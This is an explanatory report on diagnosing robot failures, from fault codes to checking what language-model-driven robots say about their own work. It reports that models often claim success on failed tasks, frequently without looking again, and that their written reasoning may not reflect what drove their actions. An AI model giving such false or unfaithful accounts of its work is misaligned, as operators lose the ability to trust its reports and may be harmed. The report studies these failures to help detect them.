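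AECL blamed a switch that sensed the position of the machine's turntable, although it could not reproduce the failure. A consultant hired by the clinic's parent foundation recommended adding a position sensor that did not rely on the computer. Leveson and Turner report that AECL did not fit one at the time, and they think software probably caused the overdose. Adding hardware does not guarantee an independent check. Looking back after 30 years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson wrote that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have.

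### Reading a code

If anyone could be hurt, the robot should stay still while someone works through these steps.

1. Write down the exact code, the time and the software version before clearing anything. Look the code up in the manual for that version, and compare a second document if there is one, since the two may disagree, as Robotiq's do.
2. Find out what the robot measured. The answer should be a particular sensor. If there isn't one, the code reports a command or an inference, and someone needs to look at the part itself.
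3. Establish when the condition began, which may be well before the code appeared on the screen. If several codes came together, start with the earliest, but allow for clocks that disagree and for checks that run at different intervals.
4. Get the reading and the limit, and check which side of the limit the reading was on. "Dose input 2" could mean either. If the reading is at the very top or bottom of the sensor's range, or suspiciously close to zero, the true value may be far outside it.
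5. List what else would trigger the code, including a bad sensor, a loose cable, low voltage and a recent update. Ask how often it appears on healthy robots of the same model, and whether it tends to come with a particular operator, task or time of day.
6. Check the likeliest explanations with something that doesn't share the sensor, such as a handheld gauge or a person who was there. At Tyler the best evidence of an overdose was the patient pounding on the treatment-room door.
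7. If nobody can reproduce the fault, try again under the original conditions, at the original speed and with the original operator. If that fails too, record the cause as unknown and keep the unit's serial number, so that the next person to see the code knows it has happened before.

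## Checking what a robot says about itself

Robots that run on language models can produce sentences, such as "I placed the part in the machine", as well as fault codes. An operator can read the sentences in seconds without a manual, but still has to check whether they are true.

Suppose a robot arm stops halfway between a tray and a machine, and its screen shows "Stopped because the part fell". That message may be a program's summary of the log. Such a summary is true if every statement in it matches a log entry, the log is right, and nothing left out would change the meaning. Anyone who has the log can check the summary against it line by line. Here the log gives only the order of events, so it doesn't support the word "because".

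A language model may instead have composed the sentence afterwards, in answer to a question. In that case, the sentence is true only if the arm would have kept going had the part stayed in its gripper. A model that explains an action afterwards may have no record of the computation that produced it, and then it has to guess from the same images and messages an outsider would use. The reader can't tell whether the explanation is a good guess or comes from a record.

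The model may instead have written the sentence before the arm stopped, in a reasoning trace, which is text that a model writes before it acts and presents as its reasons. Unlike a later explanation, a trace can influence the movement. The sentence is true if the part had fallen and the arm stopped for that reason. Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that the reasons in it produced the action. A faithful trace can still be wrong about the world. If the model mistakenly concluded that the part had fallen and stopped the arm for that reason, the sentence gives the real reason for the stop but describes the part incorrectly.

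### What "done" can mean

A robot's simplest self-report is the claim that a job is finished. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares robots with agents that write software. When a program ends, the operating system returns an exit code that shows whether it succeeded. A robot gets no such signal when its gripper closes on a cup, so an engineer has to build the check.

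*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a proposal from Grid Robotics, divides the check of a robot's account into four questions: whether the robot accepted the request, whether the movement ended, whether the physical effect holds, and whether the result is what the user wanted. In its example, a grasp ends as commanded and the program reports success, but the cup is still on the shelf. The proposal also separates "the cup was grasped" from "the cup is still held". Only the first remains true if the cup slips out during the lift.

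### How often a claimed success is real

A false completion claim is a report of success on a task that failed. Researchers usually count these claims in simulation, where a hidden program can check the position of every object.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking blocks or hanging a mug on a rack. The model looks at camera images, writes programs that move the arms, and ends the attempt by calling a function to report whether it succeeded. A hidden program also judges the attempt, but the model never receives its verdict. Each model made three attempts at each task, 75 in all.

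GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 14 of its 20 failures (70.0%). Claude Opus 5 correctly reported 36.8% of its failures in the researchers' own control software and 29.3% in Claude Code. These percentages include attempts that hit a time or call limit before the model reported anything. Without those attempts, Astra correctly reported 14 of 17 failures (82%). Opus 5 correctly reported 14 of 27 in the researchers' software and 12 of 23 in Claude Code, both 52%, so the difference between its two setups came from the unfinished attempts.

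*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 simulated tasks, from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to fitting a graphics card, with 13 ways of commanding the robot. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Astra did so in 70.9%. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), language models had to tidy a simulated two-room home. DeepSeek V3.1, heavily compressed to run on local computers, reported success in all 306 trials of a task that involved swapping a mug and a cube, but it swapped them correctly in only 75.5%.

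An operator who reads "done" needs to know how likely it is that the job really is done. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, h the share of successes that the robot claims as successes, and f the share of failures that it claims as successes. Then the chance that a claimed success is real is:

sh / (sh + (1 − s)f)

The table applies this to the three studies. The counts for RUIBench follow from its published percentages and its 390 attempts per model.

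| Model | Study | Attempts that succeeded | Failures claimed as successes | Claimed successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Lyu and colleagues | 73% | 15% | 54 of 57 (95%) |
| Claude Opus 5, researchers' software | Lyu and colleagues | 49% | 34% | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | Lyu and colleagues | 45% | 27% | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Bai and colleagues | 72% | 71% | 280 of 358 (78%) |
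| Claude Opus 5.5 | Bai and colleagues | 70% | 82% | 273 of 369 (74%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1, swapping task | Shaji and colleagues | 75% | 100% | 231 of 306 (75%) |

DeepSeek's claim was worthless as evidence because it would have appeared whether or not the swap had worked. Opus 5.5's claims in RUIBench were barely better, raising the probability that a task had succeeded only from 70% to 74%. Astra's claims in CodeActionBench raised it from 73% to 95%.

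Reports of failure were much more reliable. In the three CodeActionBench setups, 40 of 42 were correct. Of the 36 attempts that ended without a report, 32 had failed. In RUIBench, the percentages imply that every attempt without a completion claim failed. An operator can therefore usually believe a robot that reports failure, but the scene may still have changed. Across all nine CodeActionBench setups, the simulated world kept running during 2,783 of the 4,045 movements that the robot didn't complete, so objects may have shifted during them.

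### Why the rate varies

Astra claimed success after 15% of its failures in one study and 71% in the other, although it completed almost the same share of tasks in both. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model's false-claim rate in one setup will hold on another robot. The tasks, cameras and commands all differed between the studies. The way of reporting failure may also have mattered. In CodeActionBench, the model has to state whether it succeeded, while in RUIBench it either claims completion or gives up. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

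Many of the models did not look again before reporting. Bai and colleagues found that 69.7% of Opus 5.5's false claims and 92.1% of Astra's were made without another observation. On a real robot arm, an Opus program placed three dominoes and declared the task complete without checking their spacing.

False claims of completion probably matter more on real robots, because real robots fail more often than simulated ones. On five tasks with the real arm, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39.4% of attempts and Astra in 56.9%. If both claimed completion after every success, and after failures as often as they did in simulation, only 44% of Opus 5.5's claims and 65% of Astra's would be true.

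In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested mostly older models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. Their framework, VIGIL, scores the robot's final report separately from the state of the house. The robot has only its own camera view and gets no signal that an action has worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 56.4% of its attempts with a correct report of a completed task and 24.6% with a false report. The corresponding figures were 24.7% and 54.0% for GPT-5.4, and 21.1% and 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. Leaving out correct reports of failure, about 70% of Gemini's reports were right, compared with 31% of GPT-5.4's and 23% of Claude Sonnet 4's. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table, since some VIGIL tasks ask for the state of an object, such as whether a lamp is on.

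In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the robot had made no progress. The models may have misjudged the scene, or they may have reported success just to end the attempt. VIGIL can't distinguish these explanations. InternVL3.5-38B also made the opposite mistake. It reached the goal in 399 attempts, but in 201 of them it carried on without reporting anything until its steps ran out, so the lack of a report is weaker evidence of failure for that model.

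The researchers then told the models when an object was too far away to reach or a path was blocked. This raised Gemini's rate of correctly reported successes by 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points. Better information about individual actions helped most when the model's final report already depended on the state of the house.

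### Checking the job as well as the steps

Bai and colleagues automatically checked every grasp and placement, using measurements from the robot and its cameras. The checks agreed with human judgements on 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements, but they hardly reduced false claims of completion. Without checks, the models failed 16 of 60 attempts and claimed completion in 14 of those 16. They claimed completion in 13 of 16 failed attempts when the software reported failed actions to the model, and in 15 of 20 when it also retried those actions. Because the checks cover individual actions, they can all pass even when the blocks form the wrong structure.

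Judging the whole job from its final images worked better. For 23 of the tasks, the researchers gave a fresh model only the last images the original model had received. This judge caught 70.2% of Opus 5.5's false claims and 80.9% of Astra's. For Astra, the judge was the same model without the history of the attempt. The images therefore contained enough evidence to reject most of the false claims, but the model controlling the robot hadn't used it.

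A judge will also reject some real successes. Suppose it wrongly rejects one in ten (an invented figure) and performs equally well on all 30 tasks. Of Opus 5.5's 369 claims, it would accept about 246 real successes and 29 false ones, so roughly 90% of the accepted claims would be real, compared with 74% without the judge. It would also reject about 27 real successes, which someone would have to inspect or the robot would have to repeat.

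The robot can use such verdicts to decide when to try again. Wang and colleagues work out how much this helps when a judge checks every step. If a step succeeds with probability p on each try, the judge is right with probability α, and the robot may try k times, the chance that it really completes the step and moves on is:

pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

Here r is the chance that the judge calls for another try, whether or not one is needed. Take a ten-step job with p = 0.85. With no retries, the robot completes all ten steps 20% of the time. With up to five tries per step, a judge that is right 90% of the time raises the completion rate to 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time raises it to 64%. A judge that guesses at random lowers it to 14%, because the tries it accepts are no more likely to have succeeded than the ones it rejects, and about once in 32 steps it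 rejects all five tries, which counts as a failure.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success. If the gripper is worn, all five tries may fail for the same reason. The formula also treats an unnecessary retry as harmless, but a robot may break a correctly placed glass by picking it up again.

### Editing the reasons

An operator can often check a robot's claim about a result by looking at the result. A claim about the robot's reasons is harder to check, because the operator has to change the reason and see whether the movement changes too.

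Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* with DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model that writes a new reasoning trace before each short sequence of movements. They used ten simulated tabletop tasks that share one scene, so the robot can tell which task to do only from the words. A program replaced object names in the instruction, the trace or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". The researchers ran 600 attempts in each condition.

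| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The bottom two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ only in the trace. Supplying the correct trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved. The trace therefore affected the robot's movement. If it had only repeated what the model could already get from the image, replacing it would have made no difference.

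But the correct trace did not fully make up for the wrong instruction. Success remained 38 points below normal, although Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15. With a correct instruction and a wrong trace, the robot did the right task about three-quarters of the time. Anyone who relied on the trace in those attempts would have misidentified the object the robot was handling.

The effect also depended on the tasks. In three other task sets, where the scene or a common goal determines more of what the robot should do, swapping names in the trace lowered success by only 3.2 to 6.2 points. The effect varies between models too. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which another model, GraspVLA, received traces that didn't match its instructions. It carried out the task in the trace 94.2% of the time and never the one in the instruction. Trinh and colleagues' own figures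 may be slightly off, because inserting a trace changed the format of the model's input, and they checked the effect of that change on only one action.

### Comparing the plan with the movement

A less intrusive test compares what the robot planned with what it did. In an example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the robot's written plan is to pick up a tin of soup, but its gripper takes the cream cheese. After training on ten long tasks, the paper's model always wrote correct plans for them, and most of its failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan.

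In their remedy, the model proposes ten possible movement sequences. A simulator predicts where each would lead, and a separate model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This method had success rates of 94% to 97% on familiar tasks and beat earlier methods by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar skills. With a new camera angle and background, its success rate was only 45%, still well above the alternatives. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged small contacts between gripper and object, or scenes where something blocked the view. A real robot would also need a good simulation of its surroundings, and the method can't help if all ten proposals are bad.

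Wu and colleagues call a match between plan and result "faithfulness", but a match shows only that the robot did what the text described. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It calls reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful only if it reflects the process that chose the action. In the paper's example, a car changes lane and the reason in its trace is a fallen tree. If that is true, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is gone. If it changes lane anyway, the tree was not the reason, even though the plan and the movement matched.

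This test is difficult to run on every decision, so Foutter and colleagues also check whether the account is consistent. They compare the scene with its description, the description with the justification, the justification with the chosen manoeuvre, and both the manoeuvre and the justification with the car's planned path. Any mismatch counts against the account. An account that passes may still be unfaithful, because the network could compute the path directly from the images and generate a matching explanation alongside it.

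Even on this weaker test, a model trained on annotated examples passed all five comparisons in only 27.7% of about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. Further training that rewarded only an accurate path raised this to 43.4%. Adding a reward for consistency raised it to 61.4%, with a path error about 4% larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the comparisons and had also labelled the examples used to train the reward program to recognise consistency, so some of the improvement may come from text that fits Gemini's criteria without being more consistent. In a check on 100 traces, though, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the comparison.

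The researchers also compared Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo before and after training by trial and error, using 200 scenes. The later version often predicted a better path even when a human annotator judged its reasoning equal or worse. At least some of the improvement in driving apparently did not come from better written reasoning.

A final test used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one scene, the model trained only for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist, then planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, but steered without braking. The model trained for consistency did best, but its text and path both responded to the added hazard in only about five of the 66 scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo.

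### Why a real influence can be an incomplete account

DeepThinkVLA's movements depend on its reasoning trace, the camera image and the instruction. Changing the trace can therefore change what the robot does, even if the trace leaves out an input that influenced the movement more.

A car might brake both because the light is red and because the vehicle ahead is braking, while its trace mentions only the light. If a researcher changes "red" to "green" in the trace, the car might brake in 70 of 100 runs instead of all 100. The sentence about the light had some effect, but it doesn't explain the 70 runs in which the car still braked. An engineer who trusted the trace might not check how the car responds to other vehicles.

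A trace can also be false without causing a failure. DeepThinkVLA did the right task even though its text named the wrong object. A robot can have a good plan and still fail because it misses the object, so the outcome of a run doesn't prove whether the trace was accurate.

### What the accounts are good for

These accounts are quick to read and help an engineer decide where to look first. If the trace names the soup but the gripper goes to the cream cheese, the engineer can start with the part of the system that produces movements. If the trace names the cream cheese, it is better to start with the instruction or the robot's perception of the scene. A person can sometimes correct the robot through the trace, too. Trinh and colleagues cite earlier work by Zawalski and colleagues in which rewriting the trace based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

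An unfaithful account can still help an engineer decide what to check. If its suggestion is wrong but takes a minute to check, the engineer loses only a minute. The account does more harm if it is plausible enough to end the search. This happened when a gripper missed a drawer's handle and Sun and colleagues' system decided that the drawer was blocked. The model's stated confidence doesn't help to catch such errors, since it was unrelated to accuracy in Pathak and Krishna's tests.

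A robot's wrong report can also affect its later tasks. Shaji and colleagues' robot stores its own judgment of whether it succeeded at each task and consults these records before the next one. One model, Qwen3 Coder, did slightly worse on the harder task as its records accumulated, and the researchers suspect this was because some records listed failures as successes. They recommend that a person or a separate model check each judgment before the robot stores it.

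A trace that can steer the robot is also a security risk, because anyone who can change the text before the robot acts on it can redirect the movement. On balance, these accounts are worth keeping as long as the log marks them as the model's statements and investigators treat them as leads to check. This holds whether or not the accounts help people understand the robot.

### Checks an operator can apply

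The best way to check a robot's claim that it has finished a job is with a sensor it did not use to make the claim. If an arm reports that it has put a 3 kg part in a tray, a scale under the tray should show 3 kg more. A second reading from the gripper is less useful, because it can show that the fingers opened but not where the part went. The measurement should also come after the arm has moved away, in case the arm knocks the part over as it leaves.

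Where no such sensor exists, a separate person or model can judge the result. The judge should get the goal and a new picture, preferably from a different camera, but not the robot's report, which might influence the answer. Some errors are too small for this method. Bai and colleagues note that a T-shirt folded 2 cm out of place was off by only about eight pixels in the camera image. Before relying on a judge, an operator should test it on staged successes and failures, counting both the failures it accepts and the successes it rejects. The same trials will show how often the robot is right when it reports that it is done.

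A picture of the result can't show why the robot acted, but the operator can test the robot's explanation by using it to make a prediction. If a mobile robot reports that it stopped because a box was in its way, it should drive on when someone removes the box and changes nothing else. With people kept clear and the speed low, the operator can run the robot five times with the box and five times without. If it stops every time, the box can't be the whole explanation, and the operator needs to check the floor, the lighting or the robot's sensors. If it stops only when the box is there, the box matters, but the robot may be reacting to the box's shadow or reflective tape, which the operator can test by changing one of them at a time.

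## Testing whether explanations help people find the fault

A true explanation can still be useless to its reader. If a gripper drops a part and the screen correctly shows "grasp lost", a technician still doesn't know whether to clean the part or replace the gearing. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to show people a failed robot and see what they do.

An explanation could help someone name the fault, choose the right repair, or recognise that the robot's account is wrong. A person may manage one without the others. For example, someone who reads "hand me the box" can make the right repair without knowing why the robot couldn't pick it up.

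Many studies ask people how much they trust the robot instead of measuring any of these abilities. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a game in which a robot damaged their trust. Average trust later recovered to 7.89 among those who got an explanation and 6.21 among those who didn't. A false explanation in the same tone might have raised trust just as much. In several experiments, ratings did not rise and fall with people's ability to find the fault, so they are not a reliable substitute for measuring it.

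### Telling people the cause

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested 70 non-experts online. A simulated robot had to carry an object from a table to a kitchen counter, and failed for one of six reasons, such as the object being hidden or too far away. Participants diagnosed six failures unaided, then 12 more with one of four kinds of explanation or none. The shortest kind named only the failed action ("could not find the object"). The other three added the cause ("because the object is hidden from view"), the last step the robot had completed, or both.

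Explanations that included the cause improved diagnosis more than those that did not. The published test statistics imply an effect size (partial eta squared) of about 0.17, and researchers conventionally call 0.14 large. People given these explanations also chose better repairs than people given none. The fullest explanation was especially useful for faults inside the robot, which were not visible in the pictures.

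But an explanation that names the cause gives away the answer, so part of this result shows only that people understood what they were told. The same team then tested explanations written by a neural network on 41 people, and these worked about as well as the scripted ones. Ten trained versions of the network had produced exactly the right sentence 82% of the time on average. The researchers used the best version, chosen by its performance on the same 12 scenes that participants saw. They don't report what people did when the network was wrong.

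Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how well people resolved a real robot's failures after different explanations. Each of 55 people helped the robot fill a shelf, part of which it couldn't reach. When it said only "I can't place the object" and "Place it for me", 2 of 11 people put the object in the right place in the first round. With the fullest explanation, 20 of 33 did. Many of the others probably used the upper shelf because they didn't realise the lower one was the problem. The people who always got the short version did no better in rounds three and four.

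Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups, so a company that relied on the questionnaire would have missed the improvement. The fullest version also asked people to put the object in the place "that is out of my reach", so some of the gain may have come from a clearer instruction. More detail did not always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot to carry, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the short version, 6 of 11 with a version that added the cause, and 32 of 33 with the fullest version.

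*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), a newer study of software agents, supports the main finding. Ten developers found the root cause 42% of the time from raw logs, 68% with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and 89% with a structured report. The other ten participants scored 18%, 52% and 76%, in the same order. The test was small, and the people who ran it had designed the structured report.

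### Watching the robot decide

Explanations can also come before anything goes wrong. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) used a small tracked robot that searched a pen for humans. It had six goals, such as avoiding an obstacle or sleeping to save its battery, and a screen highlighted whichever was active. The researchers asked people what the robot was doing and why, and scored the answers from 0 to 6.

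Among 45 people who watched a video, the average score was 1.86 without the display and 3.39 with it. Among 55 who watched the robot in person, the averages were 1.89 and 3.52. Both differences are large, at about 0.9 standard deviations. Wortham and Rogers later reported a comparable improvement in *The Muttering Robot* when the robot spoke its decisions aloud, which would suit an operator who can't look at a screen.

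People did not reliably judge their own understanding. In the video experiment, 68% of participants without the display and 74% of those with it said they understood the robot's objective, although the group with the display scored nearly twice as high. In the in-person experiment, the figures were 50% and 89%. Self-ratings are therefore weak evidence that a display helps. This also applies to *SHRIMP* (2026), where participants rated a robot as more transparent when they could see and edit its plan.

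The robot in these experiments was working normally, so participants had no fault to find. Knowing what a robot usually does should make it easier to notice when something is wrong. *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, 2021) found that people who knew more about how a robot's control system worked were better at getting it to do what they wanted. Even with the display, some people completely misunderstood Wortham and colleagues' robot. One participant with a science or engineering background thought it might be about to throw something into a bucket.

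### Early warnings and thin explanations

In *Reactive or Proactive?* (2024), LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues compared explanations given before and after a failure. Their robot had to move a screw from a bin into a caddy, a tray for parts. In one version, the robot said only "I could not complete my task." In the second, it named the failed step after the failure. In the third, it kept checking its assumptions, such as that the caddy was within reach, and gave a warning as soon as one was false. Each of 186 people watched one video of each version and picked the cause of each failure from a list.

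| | No explanation | Failed step, afterwards | False assumption, early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Trust in the robot (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |

The early warnings worked best, but they also contained more information about the cause. The researchers would have needed to test late warnings with the same information to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the added information.

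The middle column shows that naming the failed step raised trust and confidence but did not help people work out that someone had moved the bin. When the bin was empty, the robot said in effect that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. This was accurate, yet 52% of viewers concluded that the robot had failed to see screws that were there. Without an explanation, only 5% chose that answer, and the most common response was "Not sure". A worker who drew the same conclusion might clean the camera when the bin needed refilling.

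### Showing plans, reasons and uncertainty

Designers of more elaborate displays often follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes its three levels. The first shows the machine's goals and proposed actions, the second its reasoning, and the third its predicted outcomes and their uncertainty. A robot arm's display might show a plan to lift a part again, a weak grip as the likely reason the last lift failed, and a 70% chance that a tighter grip will work.

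Earlier results were mostly favourable. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes experiments in which transparency displays made people better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. But Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, narrow the claim further. Students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. A detailed display showed how the program scored each vehicle. In the first experiment, with 73 students, this display raised the share of correct advice they accepted from 88% to 92%. It did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice, and it made them more inclined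 to agree in general. Across the team's six experiments, people using detailed displays made better and faster decisions, with less effort and more trust, but the gain in accuracy came from accepting correct advice.

A test that uses only correct explanations would therefore make such a display look better than it is. Suppose the detailed display raises acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92% but lowers rejection of wrong advice from 65% to 60% (the second pair is invented). If the advice is right 80% of the time, people make the right choice in 85.6% of cases with the detailed display and 83.4% without it. If the advice is right less than 56% of the time, people choose better without the detailed display. The models that Pathak and Krishna tested diagnosed grasp failures correctly less often than that. If accepting a wrong diagnosis can injure someone, the advice has to be right more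 than 56% of the time by some margin before the detailed display is worth having.

### What designers have tried

People may miss a program's mistakes even when the evidence is shown beside its claims. Tatasciore and colleagues' detailed display showed much of the evidence this way, but it did not make participants significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. If the program did not account for rain on one vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but was missing from the program's chart, so participants could have caught the mistake by comparing the two. They had at most 24 seconds per decision in the first experiment and 30 in the second, so a maintenance engineer with an hour might do better.

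The team also let people choose when to see the extra detail, hoping they would study it more carefully if they had asked for it. People requested it on about 41% of missions, and their decisions were no more accurate. About a fifth of the people never requested it.

Other remedies have done little better. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, telling people how confident the program was did not improve their use of its advice. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), feedback meant to help people adjust their trust did not improve it either. A designer might instead show the evidence and leave out the diagnosis, so that people have to think for themselves. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that people examined extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved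 their decisions only when they also had a recommendation.

These experiments involve choosing a vehicle, so they don't rule out better results for fault diagnosis. A robot could show evidence that doesn't come from the program making the claim, such as a close-up of the empty bin next to "no screw detected". That would have exposed the mistake that misled half of LeMasurier and colleagues' viewers. This design is promising, but it needs to be tested separately.

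### More to read, more to do

Extra information can also take attention from other work. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army pilots do several simulated cockpit tasks at once while an automated system took over some of them. Showing pilots the system's state and reasons increased their workload, with an effect size of 0.35, and did not significantly increase their trust. Pilots understood and predicted the situation better without that information.

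This conflicts with Tatasciore and colleagues' pooled result, in which detailed displays reduced workload. Differences in the tasks may explain this. The students had one decision to make, and the display did some of the arithmetic for them, while the pilots had to read theirs on top of their other work. A remote assistant who handles requests from many cars may be more like the pilots. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing such information only on demand or in certain phases of a flight, although Tatasciore and colleagues' participants often didn't ask for it.

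### When the explanation is wrong

People react to wrong explanations when they notice them. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, put 232 people in a simulated self-driving car. When the car's explanations contained errors, participants rated its driving as worse, although the driving was identical. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports a similar test in which people's preference for relying on the car, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 3.65 with accurate explanations to 2.43 with a few errors and 1.60 with more. That caution would be useful if the car's perception were faulty, but it could lead an engineer to look for a driving fault when only the program that writes the explanations is broken.

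The passengers could compare the explanations with the road. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), people judged a disagreement between a family healthcare robot and someone's memory. They tended to side with the robot and assume that the person had forgotten or overlooked something, whether the robot communicated with high or low transparency. In the earlier scenario of a care robot that fails to call for help, a family with the same tendency might believe the robot over the injured woman.

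Trust can also return before anyone has found the fault. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot and then risked $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin lottery. This is a better measure of trust than a questionnaire, because a wrong choice costs money. A robot that failed and then succeeded seemed as reliable to them as one that had only succeeded. If a loose cable caused the failure, one success would be poor evidence that the failure won't happen again.

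### Gaps in the evidence

None of these robot experiments measured how well people diagnosed a fault after a deliberately wrong explanation. Most used novices, simple tasks, and videos or simulations. Video may matter less than it seems. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024) tested 24 people in person and got results consistent with an earlier online study. The participants' inexperience is harder to dismiss, since an experienced technician might ignore a bad explanation, or might trust it because the robot has usually been right.

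Developers often test whether an explanation is accurate without testing whether it helps people find the fault. The explanations produced by *HEXAR* (2026), a system for explaining robot behaviour, identified the root cause in 97% of cases, as judged by three of its co-authors, who didn't know which system had written each explanation. This is good evidence that the explanations were accurate, but it doesn't show that a user would have found the fault. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) presents another such system and leaves the user study for later.

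### Testing a display before use

A company could test an explanation display in a few days with staged failures, using the following steps.

1. Stage failures with known causes. Include pairs that look alike but need different repairs, such as an empty bin and a blocked camera, and at least one failure for which the right answer is "can't tell".
2. Recruit people who will use the display at work. Give them their normal training, time limits and other duties.
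3. Randomly assign them to the current screen, the new explanation, or the new explanation with evidence beside it. Don't show anyone the same failure twice.
4. Make some explanations wrong, preferably by reusing mistakes the system has really made. Keep them about as rare as in service, because people who meet many errors will become more suspicious than real users. Don't reveal which were wrong until the end.
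5. For each failure, ask for the cause, the next action and how sure the person is. Record the time taken and any effect on other duties. Leave questions about trust and satisfaction until last.
6. Score the trials with correct and wrong explanations separately. Before the test, set a limit on how much worse people may do with a wrong explanation than with the current screen. If two groups of 60 people each see one wrong explanation or the current screen, and about 60% answer correctly, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many people.
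7. Look at each type of failure separately, since a good average can hide one that misleads nearly everyone. For that type, show the sensor readings without a diagnosis and test again. Repeat the whole test when the robot's software or the display changes.

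## Finding the cause by testing hypotheses

An engineer who has secured the evidence and has a week to study it can do what nobody can do at the roadside, and test one explanation against another. The work goes in this order:

1. Align the clocks. Find an event that two logs both registered, such as an emergency stop, and shift one log until they match. Then check a second event an hour or so later. If the gap between the clocks has grown from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, one of them is also running at the wrong rate.
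2. Build one timeline from independent sources. Two logs that copy the same sensor count as one source.
3. List the rival causes, including pairs of faults and the possibility that the robot did nothing wrong.
4. Write down what each cause would have left in the data.
5. Run the test that separates the remaining causes best.
6. Confirm the answer by replaying the recorded inputs through the software, by simulation, or by re-enacting the event.

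Current AI models do the fourth step badly, even though it looks like a formality. An engineer who gets it wrong will draw false conclusions from accurate measurements.

### A robot with two faults

In *ROBODX*, Dan (2026) planted faults in a simulated robot's navigation software and had AI models look for them. In one task, the robot has to drive through a series of waypoints. Its heading gain, which sets how hard it steers back towards its route, is 0.2 instead of 2.0. A cap on the speed command is also missing, so the robot doesn't slow down properly when it turns.

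The robot fails 6 of 21 test missions when only the gain is low. It passes all 21 when only the cap is missing, because it turns quickly enough to stay on course. When both faults are present, it turns slowly while moving at full speed, so it swings wide and fails 16.

Claude Opus 5.5 had to diagnose this robot without seeing the code. It received a description of the software, the outcome of one mission and a list of twelve possible causes, some of which were pairs of faults. It could then request measurements within a total budget of 12 units.

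| Measurement | Price | Result | What Opus concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission with the network link cut | 2 | Robot stopped | Safety stop probably fine |
| Drive along an arc on a test bench | 3 | Estimated motion matched real motion | Motion estimate probably fine |
| Stream of speed commands | 1 | None lost | Nothing ruled out |
| Long run in a straight line | 2 | Robot reached 0.6 m/s, its rated maximum, and no more | Speed cap probably present |
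| Mission in rotated coordinates | 2 | Robot circled nearly four times and never finished | Low heading gain likely |
| Status of the controller | 1 | Its internal values | Not used |
| Status of the position estimator | 1 | Its internal values | Not used |

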